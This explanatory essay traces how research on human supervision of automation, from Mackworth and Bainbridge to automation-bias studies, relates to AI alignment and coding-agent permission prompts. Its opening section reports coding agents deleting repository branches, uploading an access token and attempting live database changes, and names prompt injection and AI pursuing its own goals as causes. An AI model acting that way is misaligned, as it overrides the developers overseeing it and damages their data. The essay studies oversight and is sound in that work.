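# Why supervisory control research from human factors rarely enters AI alignment work

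## What supervisory control and AI alignment each study

Human factors, also called ergonomics, is the study of how people work with machines and systems, and how to design those systems to fit them. Since the 1940s, some of its researchers have studied people who oversee automatic machines, such as pilots using an autopilot or operators in a power station. Researchers in AI alignment, a field that formed after 2000, try to make AI systems pursue what people intend. They also rely on people to oversee machines, but they seem to have drawn little on the older research. It is uncertain exactly how little they have used it, and why.

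A software developer working with a coding agent is a subject for both fields. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little intervention. A coding agent reads files, writes code and runs commands on the developer's machine. It sometimes stops to ask permission to run a command, which the developer approves or rejects. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 31% of developers used agents in 2025 and 59% in April 2026, although the second survey was smaller. The permission matters because agents sometimes take actions they shouldn't. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, gives examples from the company's internal log: its models had deleted branches of a remote code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing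 cluster, and attempted changes to a live database.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users accept 97% of the agent's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. The high approval rate proves little by itself, since most of the commands are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers do coding work without telling them which behaviour it was measuring, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check, which reads each proposed action and blocks risky ones, stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has since made that check the default on most of its subscription plans.

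The testers weren't risking projects of their own, so developers guarding live data might do better. Each tester also encountered only one planted command, so the drop from 17% to 5% compares different people rather than tracking one person as they tire. Still, working developers describe something similar. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without a close look.

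A human factors researcher would ask how often a dangerous prompt comes up and whether anyone can stay alert for something so rare. They would also ask whether the prompt shows enough for a person to judge the command in a few seconds, and whether ten well-chosen prompts would work better than a hundred. The falling refusal rate looks like a vigilance decrement, in which people detect fewer rare signals the longer they keep watch, but habituation to a familiar dialogue box could also explain it.

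An alignment researcher would more likely start by asking why the model proposed the command. Anthropic's engineers list four possible reasons. The agent may have understood the goal but overstepped, misjudged how far the damage would spread, followed instructions that an attacker planted in a file or web page, or pursued a goal of its own. The researcher would then ask what in training encouraged the behaviour, whether a better training signal would remove it, and whether a second AI could catch what the person misses. Anthropic's automatic check fits this approach, although a human factors engineer might also have advised taking the task away from the developer.

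### The supervisor and the rater

Supervisory control is an arrangement in which a person sets goals for an automatic system, watches it work and steps in when needed. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, explained that the name comes from an analogy with managing staff, where a supervisor gives general directives and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. Their broad definition covers any case in which a computer turns a person's commands into detailed actions or condenses complex data for display. Their strict definition also requires the computer to close a control loop by sensing the results of its actions and responding to them, with only blanket authorization from the person. A coding agent fits the strict definition well because it runs a test,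 reads the error message and tries again, often without asking anyone.

Sheridan and Hennessy divided the supervisor's work into a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the experience to plan better. Developers do all five when they work with AI agents. Intervening is common. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 69.2% of survey respondents reported interrupting, redirecting or stopping agents when necessary. Learning can go badly, however. One practitioner in the same study recalled worrying about permissions at first, then paying less attention as the requests became familiar. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and Anthropic found that many of these rules were broad enough to allow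 practically anything. Sheridan and Hennessy argued that how trustworthy a machine seems determines the operator's behaviour, regardless of how trustworthy it actually is.

Alignment researchers often have a different person in mind, one who rates a model's outputs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model on these ratings. A paid rater might compare two answers and mark the better one, and training then pushes the model towards the kind of answer that raters prefer. The rater has no running process to steer or stop. A developer who approves a bad command may lose a database that afternoon, whereas raters who approve confident falsehoods cause harm later, because the model learns to produce more of them.

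That danger grows as the work gets harder to judge. Scalable oversight means supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided, such as by giving the rater a second AI's critique of the answer or having two AIs debate it. Google DeepMind calls this amplified oversight because "scalable" may also refer to checking a very large number of outputs, which is a different problem (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025, *Human-AI Complementarity*).

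### Where each field looks

The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society has adopted a definition, given in its *Other Definitions of HF E*, under which the discipline seeks to understand "interactions among humans and other elements of a system". It studies the person and the machine together. Sheridan and Hennessy, recounting the history of their field, described a stage at which researchers had come to treat the two as coupled parts of one loop that "cannot be analyzed separately". On this view, a refusal rate of 13.6% describes the combination of testers, prompts, workload and agent, and it may change if the prompt or the pace of work changes, even with the same people and the same model.

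Human-computer interaction (HCI), the study and design of how people use computers, is closely related to human factors but has had its own conferences and journals since the early 1980s. *HCI*, part of a model curriculum from the computing society ACM, describes the field's concern as the design of interactions between human activities and the computational systems that support them. The boundary between the two fields is loose, and NASA counts HCI as part of human factors.

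Alignment researchers mostly study the machine and its training signal. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind plans to prevent misalignment, defined as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. Under this plan, developers would improve their ability to get good oversight, use that oversight to improve the model, and work out which tasks need it for the model to behave well generally. People mainly supply judgements for training. In case training fails, the plan adds monitoring and restricted access as a second line of defence, which is inspired by computer security and treats the AI as an untrusted insider.

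Two of their assumptions lead them to focus less on the human overseer. They see no fundamental barrier to AI surpassing human ability, and they prepare for that possibility. Supervision gets harder as the gap in ability widens, so for sufficiently powerful systems their approach "does not rely purely on human overseers". They also set aside "mistakes", their term for harms that the AI did not know its outputs would cause, because they think standard safety engineering works well when there is no adversary. Much of human factors research is about such cases, including autopilots that fail without any intent to hide the failure.

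The difference is one of emphasis, and a study from the same company is an exception. Jain and colleagues studied raters and an AI fact-checker as a team, using 1,918 sentences from the answers of Google's Gemini model. The AI alone judged 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people judged 71.3% correctly and the AI 60.5%. Sending those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and giving the raters the AI's search results and evidence raised it to 91.3%. Showing them the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence made them rely on it too much. Jain and colleagues concluded that amplified oversight is "fundamentally" an HCI problem.

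### Oversight, control and supervision

Unclear vocabulary makes the two fields harder to compare. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) found that many writers on management and AI use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably or never define them. They consider this a practical problem because the EU's AI Act and other official frameworks call for human oversight, and a company can't show that it has met a requirement whose meaning is unclear.

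They propose using "control" for operational measures, technical or human, that act before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. "Oversight" would mean work done after the fact, or at the level of policy and governance, to detect failures, repair them or create incentives against repeating them. "Supervision" covers both. By these definitions, RLHF counts as control because it shapes the model before anyone uses it, and so does the developer's approval of a command. A later review of the agent's logs is oversight. Their own scheme does not always follow this distinction, since it classes real-time monitoring by a person as "active oversight" and also counts adversarial testing before release as oversight.

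Manheim and Homewood give the example of a quality inspector at the end of an automated production line. A manager can describe this as two systems, an automated line and a person overseeing it, or as a single system with a human in the loop. They treat the choice as a management decision that affects how the firm runs the line. The example bears directly on the difference between the fields because human factors researchers habitually choose the single-system description.

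*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) includes monitoring, validating, intervening and overriding in human oversight. This covers much of what Manheim and Homewood would call control and comes close to supervisory control in the older sense. The paper also observes that agents now ask their own users for approval, so the user and the overseer become the same person. "AI control" usually refers to safeguards meant to hold even if a model is misaligned, such as the second line of defence at Google DeepMind. A search of alignment papers for "supervisory control" would therefore miss relevant work under other names, while a search for "control" alone would return many papers on a different topic.

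### Borrowing and rediscovery

Research can enter another field in three ways: its works are cited there, its methods are used there, or its people move there.

Citations are the clearest sign of contact between the two fields, but may involve the least engagement. Manheim and Homewood write that human-in-the-loop arrangements can give effective control if they are well designed, but have problems that can make them less useful or even harmful, depending on the design and context. They note that this is not new, citing only Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Jain and colleagues use human factors research more directly. They take the idea of calibrated reliance from Lee and See (2004), which means relying on a system only as much as its actual reliability warrants, and test forms of AI assistance against it. They present this as a contribution of HCI, though Lee and See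 published in the journal *Human Factors*. Human factors findings can evidently reach alignment through a neighbouring field without being identified as human factors research.

Methods are harder to transfer between the two fields. Human factors researchers have long used levels of automation, a scale that ranks work from fully manual to fully automatic by who decides and who acts. Other researchers had adapted the idea to AI agents as five user roles, from operator to observer, and Wu and colleagues used those roles in a draft survey. Developers in the pilot found the options slow and difficult to interpret, so the final version used a simpler five-point scale.

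*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, and draws on human factors, HCI, psychology, law and several other disciplines to define human oversight of AI. A shared seminar is weaker evidence of exchange between the fields than career moves would be. Human factors specialists who joined alignment teams would bring habits and unwritten knowledge that don't appear in reference lists.

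Researchers can also reach a similar finding independently, without any of these links. Anthropic's experiment with the planted command may be an example. Its announcement doesn't mention human factors research, while Wu and colleagues, writing about the same kind of prompt a few months later, cite earlier work showing that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks. But product announcements seldom include references, and someone at Anthropic may have known the literature well. Some ideas are also simple enough that people can reach them without having read the earlier work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that people cannot approve every action as agents take on longer and more complex tasks. Sheridan and Hennessy wrote in 1984 that a supervisor cannot be aware of every event in a complex system at once.

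"Rarely" is a matter of degree, and part of the evidence for it is indirect. Citations, shared authorship and funding leave public records, but influence through a conversation or a half-remembered university course does not. The answer also depends on what counts as alignment research. Wu and colleagues work in software engineering, and the Dagstuhl group describes its subject as an emerging field of its own. If both count, the separation looks much smaller.

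## 1940 to 2010: research on people who supervise automatic machines

### From knobs and dials to computers

Many machines built for the Second World War were poorly suited to their operators. Crews could not read some displays, smaller pilots could not reach some cockpit controls, and designers often had not worked out what a gunner or radio operator needed to sense and decide. Government laboratories recruited psychologists, physiologists and doctors to correct these faults, work sometimes nicknamed "knobs and dials engineering".

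Thomas Sheridan, the MIT engineer who co-edited the 1984 workshop report on supervisory control, gives this account in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (2020). The 2020 date is for a reprint in an Italian journal. The essay reviews the years 1940 to 1985 but mentions the Chernobyl accident of 1986 and the shooting down of an airliner over the Persian Gulf in 1988, so Sheridan finished it in 1988 at the earliest. When he wrote its remarks about the future, he had seen expert systems and industrial robots, but not the web.

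Sheridan divides the period into three fifteen-year phases. In the first, researchers studied displays and controls, collected their results in handbooks for designers, and founded the Human Factors Society in the United States and the Ergonomics Research Society in Britain. Aircraft manufacturers were probably the first commercial firms to take the work seriously, because bad design led to pilot error. Carmakers followed but often put styling first. He writes that the nuclear power industry "discovered" human factors only after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

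During the Second World War, radar operators on eight-hour shifts were missing many targets after a fairly short time, and the Royal Air Force asked for a study. The psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to find the best shift length, as Shalev recounts in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. In Mackworth's "Clock Test", people watched a six-inch pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps and had to report when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. Anyone looking for the jumps could see them easily, but accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then declined more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. A telephone message partway through restored performance for a while, so eye fatigue alone could not explain the decline. Psychologists still disagree about whether people lose attention because the task is monotonous or because sustained watching exhausts them.

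In the second phase, from 1955 to 1970, engineers described the operator with the mathematics they already used for machines. Arnold Tustin had started this in 1944 with a study of how a man aims a power-driven gun. A pilot who sees that the aircraft is off course moves the stick, sees the new error and corrects again, so pilot and aircraft form a loop. In 1965, Duane McRuer and colleagues showed that pilots adjust their responses to suit the aircraft, so pilot and aircraft together behave in much the same way whatever the aircraft. They concluded that engineers should model the two together rather than the pilot alone. Sheridan reports that the best of these equations predicted people's responses with 95% accuracy.

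Psychologists borrowed other tools from engineering, including signal detection theory, which engineers had developed during the war for radar and sonar. The theory distinguishes between a person's ability to tell signals from background noise and their willingness to report them. The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Suppose an observer's hit rate falls from 85% to 75% during a watch, while the false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 2%. Sensitivity is about 2.7 at both times. The observer can detect signals as well as before but has become more reluctant to report them, so extra rest might help less than a reminder of how serious a miss can be. Counting missed signals without false alarms can't show whether an observer has become less sensitive or more reluctant to report.

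These models worked for steering and for narrowly defined decisions. In the third phase, from 1970 to 1985, computers took over much of the steering, and Sheridan judged the older models "relatively helpless" with word processing, spreadsheets, medical diagnosis or managing investments. Respectable psychologists, who had long refused to study thinking because they couldn't observe it directly, now began to model it with computer programs.

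### Supervising robots under the sea

Much of the early research on supervisory control concerned robot arms on the seabed. Commercial divers in the North Sea were dying at a high rate, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could do their work alone. The compromise was a machine that could handle short stretches of a job while a person on the surface planned and watched. The US Navy was developing such an arm for a free-swimming submersible at its Naval Ocean Systems Center, and a report from the center records that the Office of Naval Research sponsored Sheridan's work at MIT. NASA had a similar problem, because signals take too long to reach a distant spacecraft for anyone to steer it by hand.

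A system that T. L. Brooks built in Sheridan's laboratory shows what the supervisor did. To program a robot arm to take a nut off a bolt, the operator placed the arm on the nut, pressed a button to record the position, and entered commands to grip the nut, turn it 180 degrees and pull. If the arm met more than a set amount of resistance, the nut was still on the thread, so the program made the arm move back, let go and turn the nut again. If it met less, the nut was free. The operator could save the routine and run it with one button, or take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick. This meets the strict definition of supervisory control because the computer itself closed the control loop.

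By 1980 the armed services wanted a broader scientific basis for such designs. The Office of Naval Research, the Air Force and the Army asked the National Research Council to set up a committee on human factors, and NASA and the National Science Foundation later joined as sponsors. In February 1983 the committee held a two-day meeting in Sarasota, Florida, with nine experts, including researchers from NASA, the nuclear supplier Westinghouse and Risø, Denmark's national laboratory. Sheridan and Hennessy edited the resulting report. The experts admitted to being "neophytes" at designing systems in which a person directs a computer-controlled process, and they disagreed about how to study such systems. Researchers can't safely cause faults in a working power station, realistic simulators are expensive, and a simple laboratory task may leave out what matters most in the real task.

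Their account of the supervisor's five tasks was more settled. Planning means deciding what the computer should do and when to shut the process down, and instructing means programming those decisions into it. While monitoring, the supervisor watches normal operation, makes small adjustments and gets feedback with little or no delay. Intervening means interrupting the automatic loop to stop a task, deal with an emergency or make a repair. It usually leads to new instructions. Learning feeds back into planning only at long intervals. The division of work between person and computer varies. In a nuclear plant, electronic equipment inserts the boron rods in an extreme emergency, but the operators take the follow-up actions and manage less threatening failures entirely themselves. The group also expected one supervisor to serve several machines at once, which later researchers called fan-out.

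Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, had already set out the choices for dividing a decision between person and computer. Their ten levels of automation became the best-known idea in this literature. In the condensed version that most later authors use, the levels are:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and acts |
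| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes it within a limited time |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

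A coding agent that asks permission for each command works at level 5. If it runs the commands and then reports them, it works at level 7.

The condensed list leaves out much of the original table. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) point out in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that the table ran to three pages, with separate columns for what the person and the computer did and arrows showing how each depended on the other. The table's title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", but other researchers applied the levels to whole jobs and teams, and Sheridan later said he was surprised that people had taken them so seriously. A job contains many steps, each of which may be at a different level. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) partly addressed this by dividing automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out.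 A cockpit display might gather and analyse data almost without help while leaving every decision to the pilot. Researchers still dispute whether any such scale helps designers, and Jamieson and Skraaning consider the predictive value of such scales questionable.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, doubted that moving up such a scale would relieve the operator. In her short paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she used other people's findings to reason about what engineers leave for the operator to do. The paper is about chemical plants and similar industrial processes, with some examples from aircraft.

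Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) starts with designers, who regard operators as unreliable and inefficient and try to remove them from the system. But designers also make errors, some of which later cause operating problems, and they can't automate everything. Operators are left with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection with little support for any of them.

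Automation usually leaves the operator with two jobs, watching the system and taking over when it goes wrong. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and the operator needs to be more skilled than average because the process is behaving unusually. It also requires up-to-date knowledge of the plant's state. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who has to take over an automatic plant in a hurry doesn't have that time.

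Monitoring an automatic system is harder than it seems. Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) cites Mackworth's finding that people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the display, and someone then has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers sometimes make operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

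Bainbridge thought a more serious difficulty was that engineers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working properly. A computer can take more factors into account than a person and decide faster, so nobody can verify its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge in general terms whether they look acceptable. But if the engineers chose the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should prevail when the two disagree. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she wrote. Research on scalable oversight starts from much the same difficulty.

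Most of Bainbridge's remedies had drawbacks. Automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to handle, so she wanted systems that fail obviously. If a person must follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even when this is technically less efficient. If shutting down is cheap and simple, the system should do it automatically. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator, although no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. She advised against adding artificial failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. The last irony she described is that the most reliable systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the largest investment in training.

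The evidence in Bainbridge's paper is uneven. She called it "impossible" for even highly motivated people to keep up effective attention for more than about half an hour, but Mackworth had measured a moderate decline. Her fear that a later generation of operators would lack the skills of former manual operators was a forecast. In the autopilot studies she cited, people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complicated cockpit simulation. She expected the solutions to need even more technical ingenuity than ordinary automation, and did not conclude that engineers should automate less. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies her idea to her own discipline, arguing that its reliance on training, procedures, design and more automation can also enlarge the problems it is meant to solve.

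### Testing complacency and automation bias

Bainbridge had asserted that operators won't monitor an automatic system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Aviation investigators called this complacency, and NASA's incident reporting system used it as a category, but nobody had shown its effect on performance in an experiment. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first such evidence, from 40 people who used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions.

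*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), a report for the US Navy by the same group, describes the procedure used with 24 adults. They used a joystick to keep a target centred and moved fuel between tanks to hold it at the right level, while an automatic system monitored four gauges. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block, and the system corrected most of them. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the wandering pointer and press a key. For some people, the system caught the same share of faults in every block, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For the others, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes.

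People using the system whose reliability varied soon detected more than 80% of the faults it missed. The constant-reliability group did much worse in every block after the first. When the researchers turned the automation off for the last twenty minutes, that group improved but never caught up. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that people form an early impression of a machine that always behaves the same way and stop checking it, but keep reassessing one that changes.

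However, the 1993 paper also found that people detected failures very efficiently when the gauges were their only task, whether reliability was constant or variable. They were able to monitor the gauges but neglected them when they had other work. To some extent they were also following instructions, because the researchers had told them to focus on the joystick and the fuel while still supervising the gauges. That might explain a low detection rate, but not the gap between the groups, since both had the same instructions.

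It is less clear how far this applies to a real cockpit. The most reliable setting left only two failures to find in each block, so a single miss halved a person's score. Even at that setting, the automation missed one fault in eight, which no airline would accept from an autopilot. Parasuraman and colleagues thought the problem could persist at 99% reliability or above, but they did not test this. In a more reassuring experiment from the same report, ten-minute spells of automation caused no lasting loss of performance when people resumed manual control. However, ten minutes is too short to be much of a test of Bainbridge's fear that skills would fade.

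In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) studied automation bias, which consists of two kinds of error. A person makes an error of omission by missing a problem because an automated aid did not mention it, and an error of commission by following the aid when it is wrong. The 80 participants, all students, tracked a moving target, reported when they passed points on a map and responded when gauges entered a red zone. Half of them had an automated aid.

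Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the figures for what appears to be the same experiment. Out of 100 events, the aid was right about 88, failed to mention six and gave a wrong instruction on six. The researchers warned the students that the aid could be wrong and told them that the other instruments were always accurate. Of the six events the aid failed to mention, students with the aid detected 59% and students without it detected 97%. The aided students also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although a look at the gauges or the map would have shown the error. Almost a quarter of the aided students followed all six.

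Skitka and colleagues wrote in their abstract that people without the aid outperformed those with it, but according to the NASA report, this was true only where the aid failed. Students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, and students without it to 83.68. Those with the aid gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events where it was right, and about six fewer on the twelve where it was wrong. If people kept behaving the same way, an aid like this would stop improving the total once it was wrong on about one event in five. That calculation treats every event as equally important, though, and in an aircraft one missed warning may matter more than many promptly reported map points.

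The students estimated that the aid notified them of about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, so a belief that it was nearly perfect does not explain the result. They also did not find the work easier than the other group did. Perhaps following a prompt was quicker than checking a gauge while also tracking a target.

None of these students was a pilot. The experts at the 1983 workshop had considered experienced subjects essential for research on supervisory control, and a professional pilot would have more practice at cross-checking instruments and far more reason to do it. In the trade press, Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) still applied the result to airliners, saying it should "set off alarm bells" about modern cockpits.

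### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

People also ignore automation that would help them. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley defined terms for both problems in their 1997 article "Humans and Automation: Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse". Use means that an operator chooses to turn automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, as the students did when they followed wrong instructions. Disuse is neglecting it, commonly because an alarm has gone off falsely too often, which is likely when the danger is rare. Abuse means that designers and managers automate a function without considering how people will then perform. The operator's role becomes a by-product of the automation, much as Bainbridge had described.

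Parasuraman and Riley named trust, workload and risk among the influences on an operator's choice to use automation, but found that differences between people make that choice hard to predict. Sheridan and Hennessy had earlier separated trust into two questions: whether operators can predict what a system will do, and whether they want that result. An operator can be quite certain that a backup pump will fail, for example, without wanting it to. Sheridan and Hennessy also doubted that making a system's workings more visible would always increase trust, and cited evidence that novices sometimes choose a computer's help even when they can see that they do the task better and faster themselves.

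"Trust in Automation: Designing for Appropriate Reliance", by John Lee and Katrina See (2004), is the standard treatment of the subject. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation where the person is uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, and it can differ from trust. A pilot may distrust an autopilot and still use it because there is too much else to do. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Too much trust tends to lead to misuse, and too little to disuse.

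Besides calibration, Lee and See asked how finely trust responds to differences in ability, which they called resolution, and whether it attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular moment, which they called specificity. An aid might be right 99% of the time in clear weather and 60% of the time in a storm. Someone who trusts it equally in both may be well calibrated on average over a year but trust it far too much in a storm. Lee and See thought people base their trust on how well the system has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it to do. A good designer therefore shows the user these things and does not try to increase trust for its own sake.

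The earlier experiments fit this account only partly. In the 1992 report, people whose system caught 87.5% of the faults and people whose system caught 56.25% did not differ in how well they detected the rest. People with good resolution would have watched the worse system more closely. The students in the 1999 experiment trusted their aid less than its accuracy warranted, but still followed most of its wrong instructions. Correcting their estimate of its accuracy from 81% to 94% might have made those errors more common. They needed to know which instructions to doubt, and they could have found out by checking the instruments.

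### HCI takes a separate path

While human factors researchers studied cockpits and control rooms, computers were spreading through offices. Unlike pilots, the people who used them might have had only an afternoon's training or none. They could usually undo a mistake, and some could stop using a program that annoyed them. Researchers who wanted to improve these programs cared much more about how quickly a newcomer could learn a command or find a menu item than about whether an expert would notice a rare fault after two hours of monitoring.

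In *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, Abigail Sellen and Eric Horvitz write that human-computer interaction (HCI) spent decades on designs that shape how people engage with computers, while human factors engineering "has largely taken a separate path" and studied operators of safety-critical systems. They don't explain the separation. It probably happened partly because the two fields studied different users, and partly because, as Sheridan noticed, the engineering models of the 1960s had little to offer someone using a word processor.

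Human factors and human-computer interaction (HCI) overlapped. The full title of HCI's main conference, CHI, is still "Human Factors in Computing Systems". The committee that organised the 1983 workshop on supervisory control included Thomas Landauer of Bell Laboratories and Judith Reitman Olson of the University of Michigan, who both became well known in HCI. HCI researchers also studied automation, though often with their own examples. In *Introduction to Human-Computer Interaction*, Hornbæk describes a study of a simulated crane in which people decided whether to keep using the automation based partly on how accurate it seemed and partly on how easily they could do the job themselves. Human factors researchers would recognise that finding. He also reports that people who had lived with automated lighting and motion detectors found them inflexible and hard to manage.

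HCI's most distinctive contribution on this subject was the mixed-initiative interface. Johnson and colleagues quote a definition of it as a flexible strategy in which each party contributes "what it does best". In supervisory control, the person assigns a task and the machine carries it out, whereas in a mixed-initiative system either can start something or interrupt, and the division of work changes as they go. Horvitz set out principles for such systems at the CHI conference in 1999, using a program called LookOut that read a person's email and offered to schedule meetings.

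LookOut had to decide when to act without being asked. Let p be the probability that the user wants the action, b the benefit if they do, and c the harm if they don't. Acting is better than doing nothing when pb is greater than (1 − p)c, that is, when p is greater than c/(b + c). If an unwanted calendar entry is three times as annoying as a wanted one is useful, the program should act only when it is more than 75% sure. Asking the user is also a nuisance, but less of one than a wrong action, so asking is best in a middle range of probabilities. The program can therefore offer help in one case and stay silent in the next, whereas a designer who chooses a level of automation usually fixes it for a whole class of cases. The scheme depends on good estimates of p and of how much an interruption bothers the user, and asking is nearly worthless if the user approves every request without reading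 it.

Sellen and Horvitz list four dangers of AI assistants, drawn from human factors research on aviation and process control, with Bainbridge's paper as their starting point: people fail to stay alert, struggle to take over, lose skills and trust the machine too much. Their remedies come largely from HCI, including Horvitz's own principles. Their article shows that people can combine the two literatures without much trouble, and also that in the 2020s two senior researchers still felt they had to introduce human factors research to HCI readers.

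AI researchers had less contact with human factors specialists. H. McIlvaine Parsons, a human factors specialist writing for NASA and the US Air Force in the late 1980s, complained that computer scientists and engineers rushed into automation and usually disregarded the people who studied its users. Parsons had surveyed ten major robot manufacturers for the US Army and found that no two of their handheld programming panels were alike, and that the companies had made virtually no systematic use of human factors knowledge. Developers of expert systems, programs that offered a specialist's advice to non-specialists, had apparently not asked for help at first either. Human factors specialists were interested in these programs, however, and speakers at the Human Factors Society's annual meetings gave 19 presentations on them between 1984 and 1987. Parsons was an interested party, but also criticised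 the human factors field, and thought that supervisory control still needed evidence from real systems outside the laboratories where the idea began.

### Who decides what is good

Sheridan saw a different limit in his field's methods. Man-machine researchers had taken a system's goals as given and measured performance against them. Once a telerobot could sense and act for itself, the person was left to plan, set goals and teach, so researchers studying that person had to ask where the goals came from. AI researchers were already trying to automate the planning. "Perhaps the single final role is deciding on value," Sheridan wrote, and he knew of no one who claimed that a computer could do that.

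Sheridan doubted that people would find this role easy to perform through a machine. A computer that recommends one option over another needs a numerical measure of how good each outcome is, which economists call a utility function. Psychologists had recently cast doubt on whether classical utility theory described what people value, and Sheridan thought it difficult or impossible to get supervisors to state their criteria exactly. Without those criteria, he wrote, the new systems were "essentially impossible to analyze and evaluate".

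The workshop report contains a practical version of the same problem. It describes human supervisors as far better than any automatic controller in unusual situations, partly because engineers could not quantify the criteria for good control. The experiments on complacency and automation bias avoided this problem because the researchers had decided in advance which pointer positions counted as faults.

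## 2000 to 2016: AI alignment forms in other institutions

### Norbert Wiener, whom both fields cite

In 1960, before Sheridan, the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener asked where a machine's goals come from, and researchers in both human factors and AI alignment still cite him. According to Bynum's *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, Wiener and several colleagues developed a new science of feedback while designing an anti-aircraft gun during the Second World War, and Wiener named it cybernetics. The engineers who later modelled pilot and aircraft as one loop relied on the same idea, but they also drew on Tustin, who had studied gunners this way in 1944, before Wiener's book *Cybernetics* came out.

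*Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014), an article for pilots and air traffic controllers, took up a theme from another of Wiener's books, that a computer does what it is programmed to do, which may not be what its users want or expect. Sheridan's example was the 2013 crash of Asiana flight 214 at San Francisco. The pilot chose an autopilot mode to descend faster, but the aircraft was below the altitude set in the autopilot, so it began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle, which put the automatic throttle into a mode that no longer controlled airspeed. None of the three people watching noticed, and the aircraft hit a seawall.

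Alignment researchers more often cite *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), an essay in *Science*. Wiener described draughts programs that could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of learning. He feared that such machines would pursue goals too literally. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles, and a machine trained on war games could win on points at the cost of national survival. He also feared that nobody would stop one in time, because a supervisor with an off switch might lack the information to know when to press it. He compared the supervisor to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand because the brain gets no feedback about their position.

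In his best-known sentence, Wiener wrote that if we can't interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one we really desire. We might be unable to interfere, he explained in the same sentence, because the machine acts so fast that "we have not the data to intervene before the action is complete". *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), one of the first technical papers on alignment, opens with this sentence but replaces the explanation with an ellipsis. The omission matches the way the two fields divided Wiener's subject. Alignment researchers took up the machine's purpose, while human factors researchers studied whether a person has the data and the time to intervene. The omission doesn't prove anything about what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had read, since writers shorten quotations for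 many reasons.

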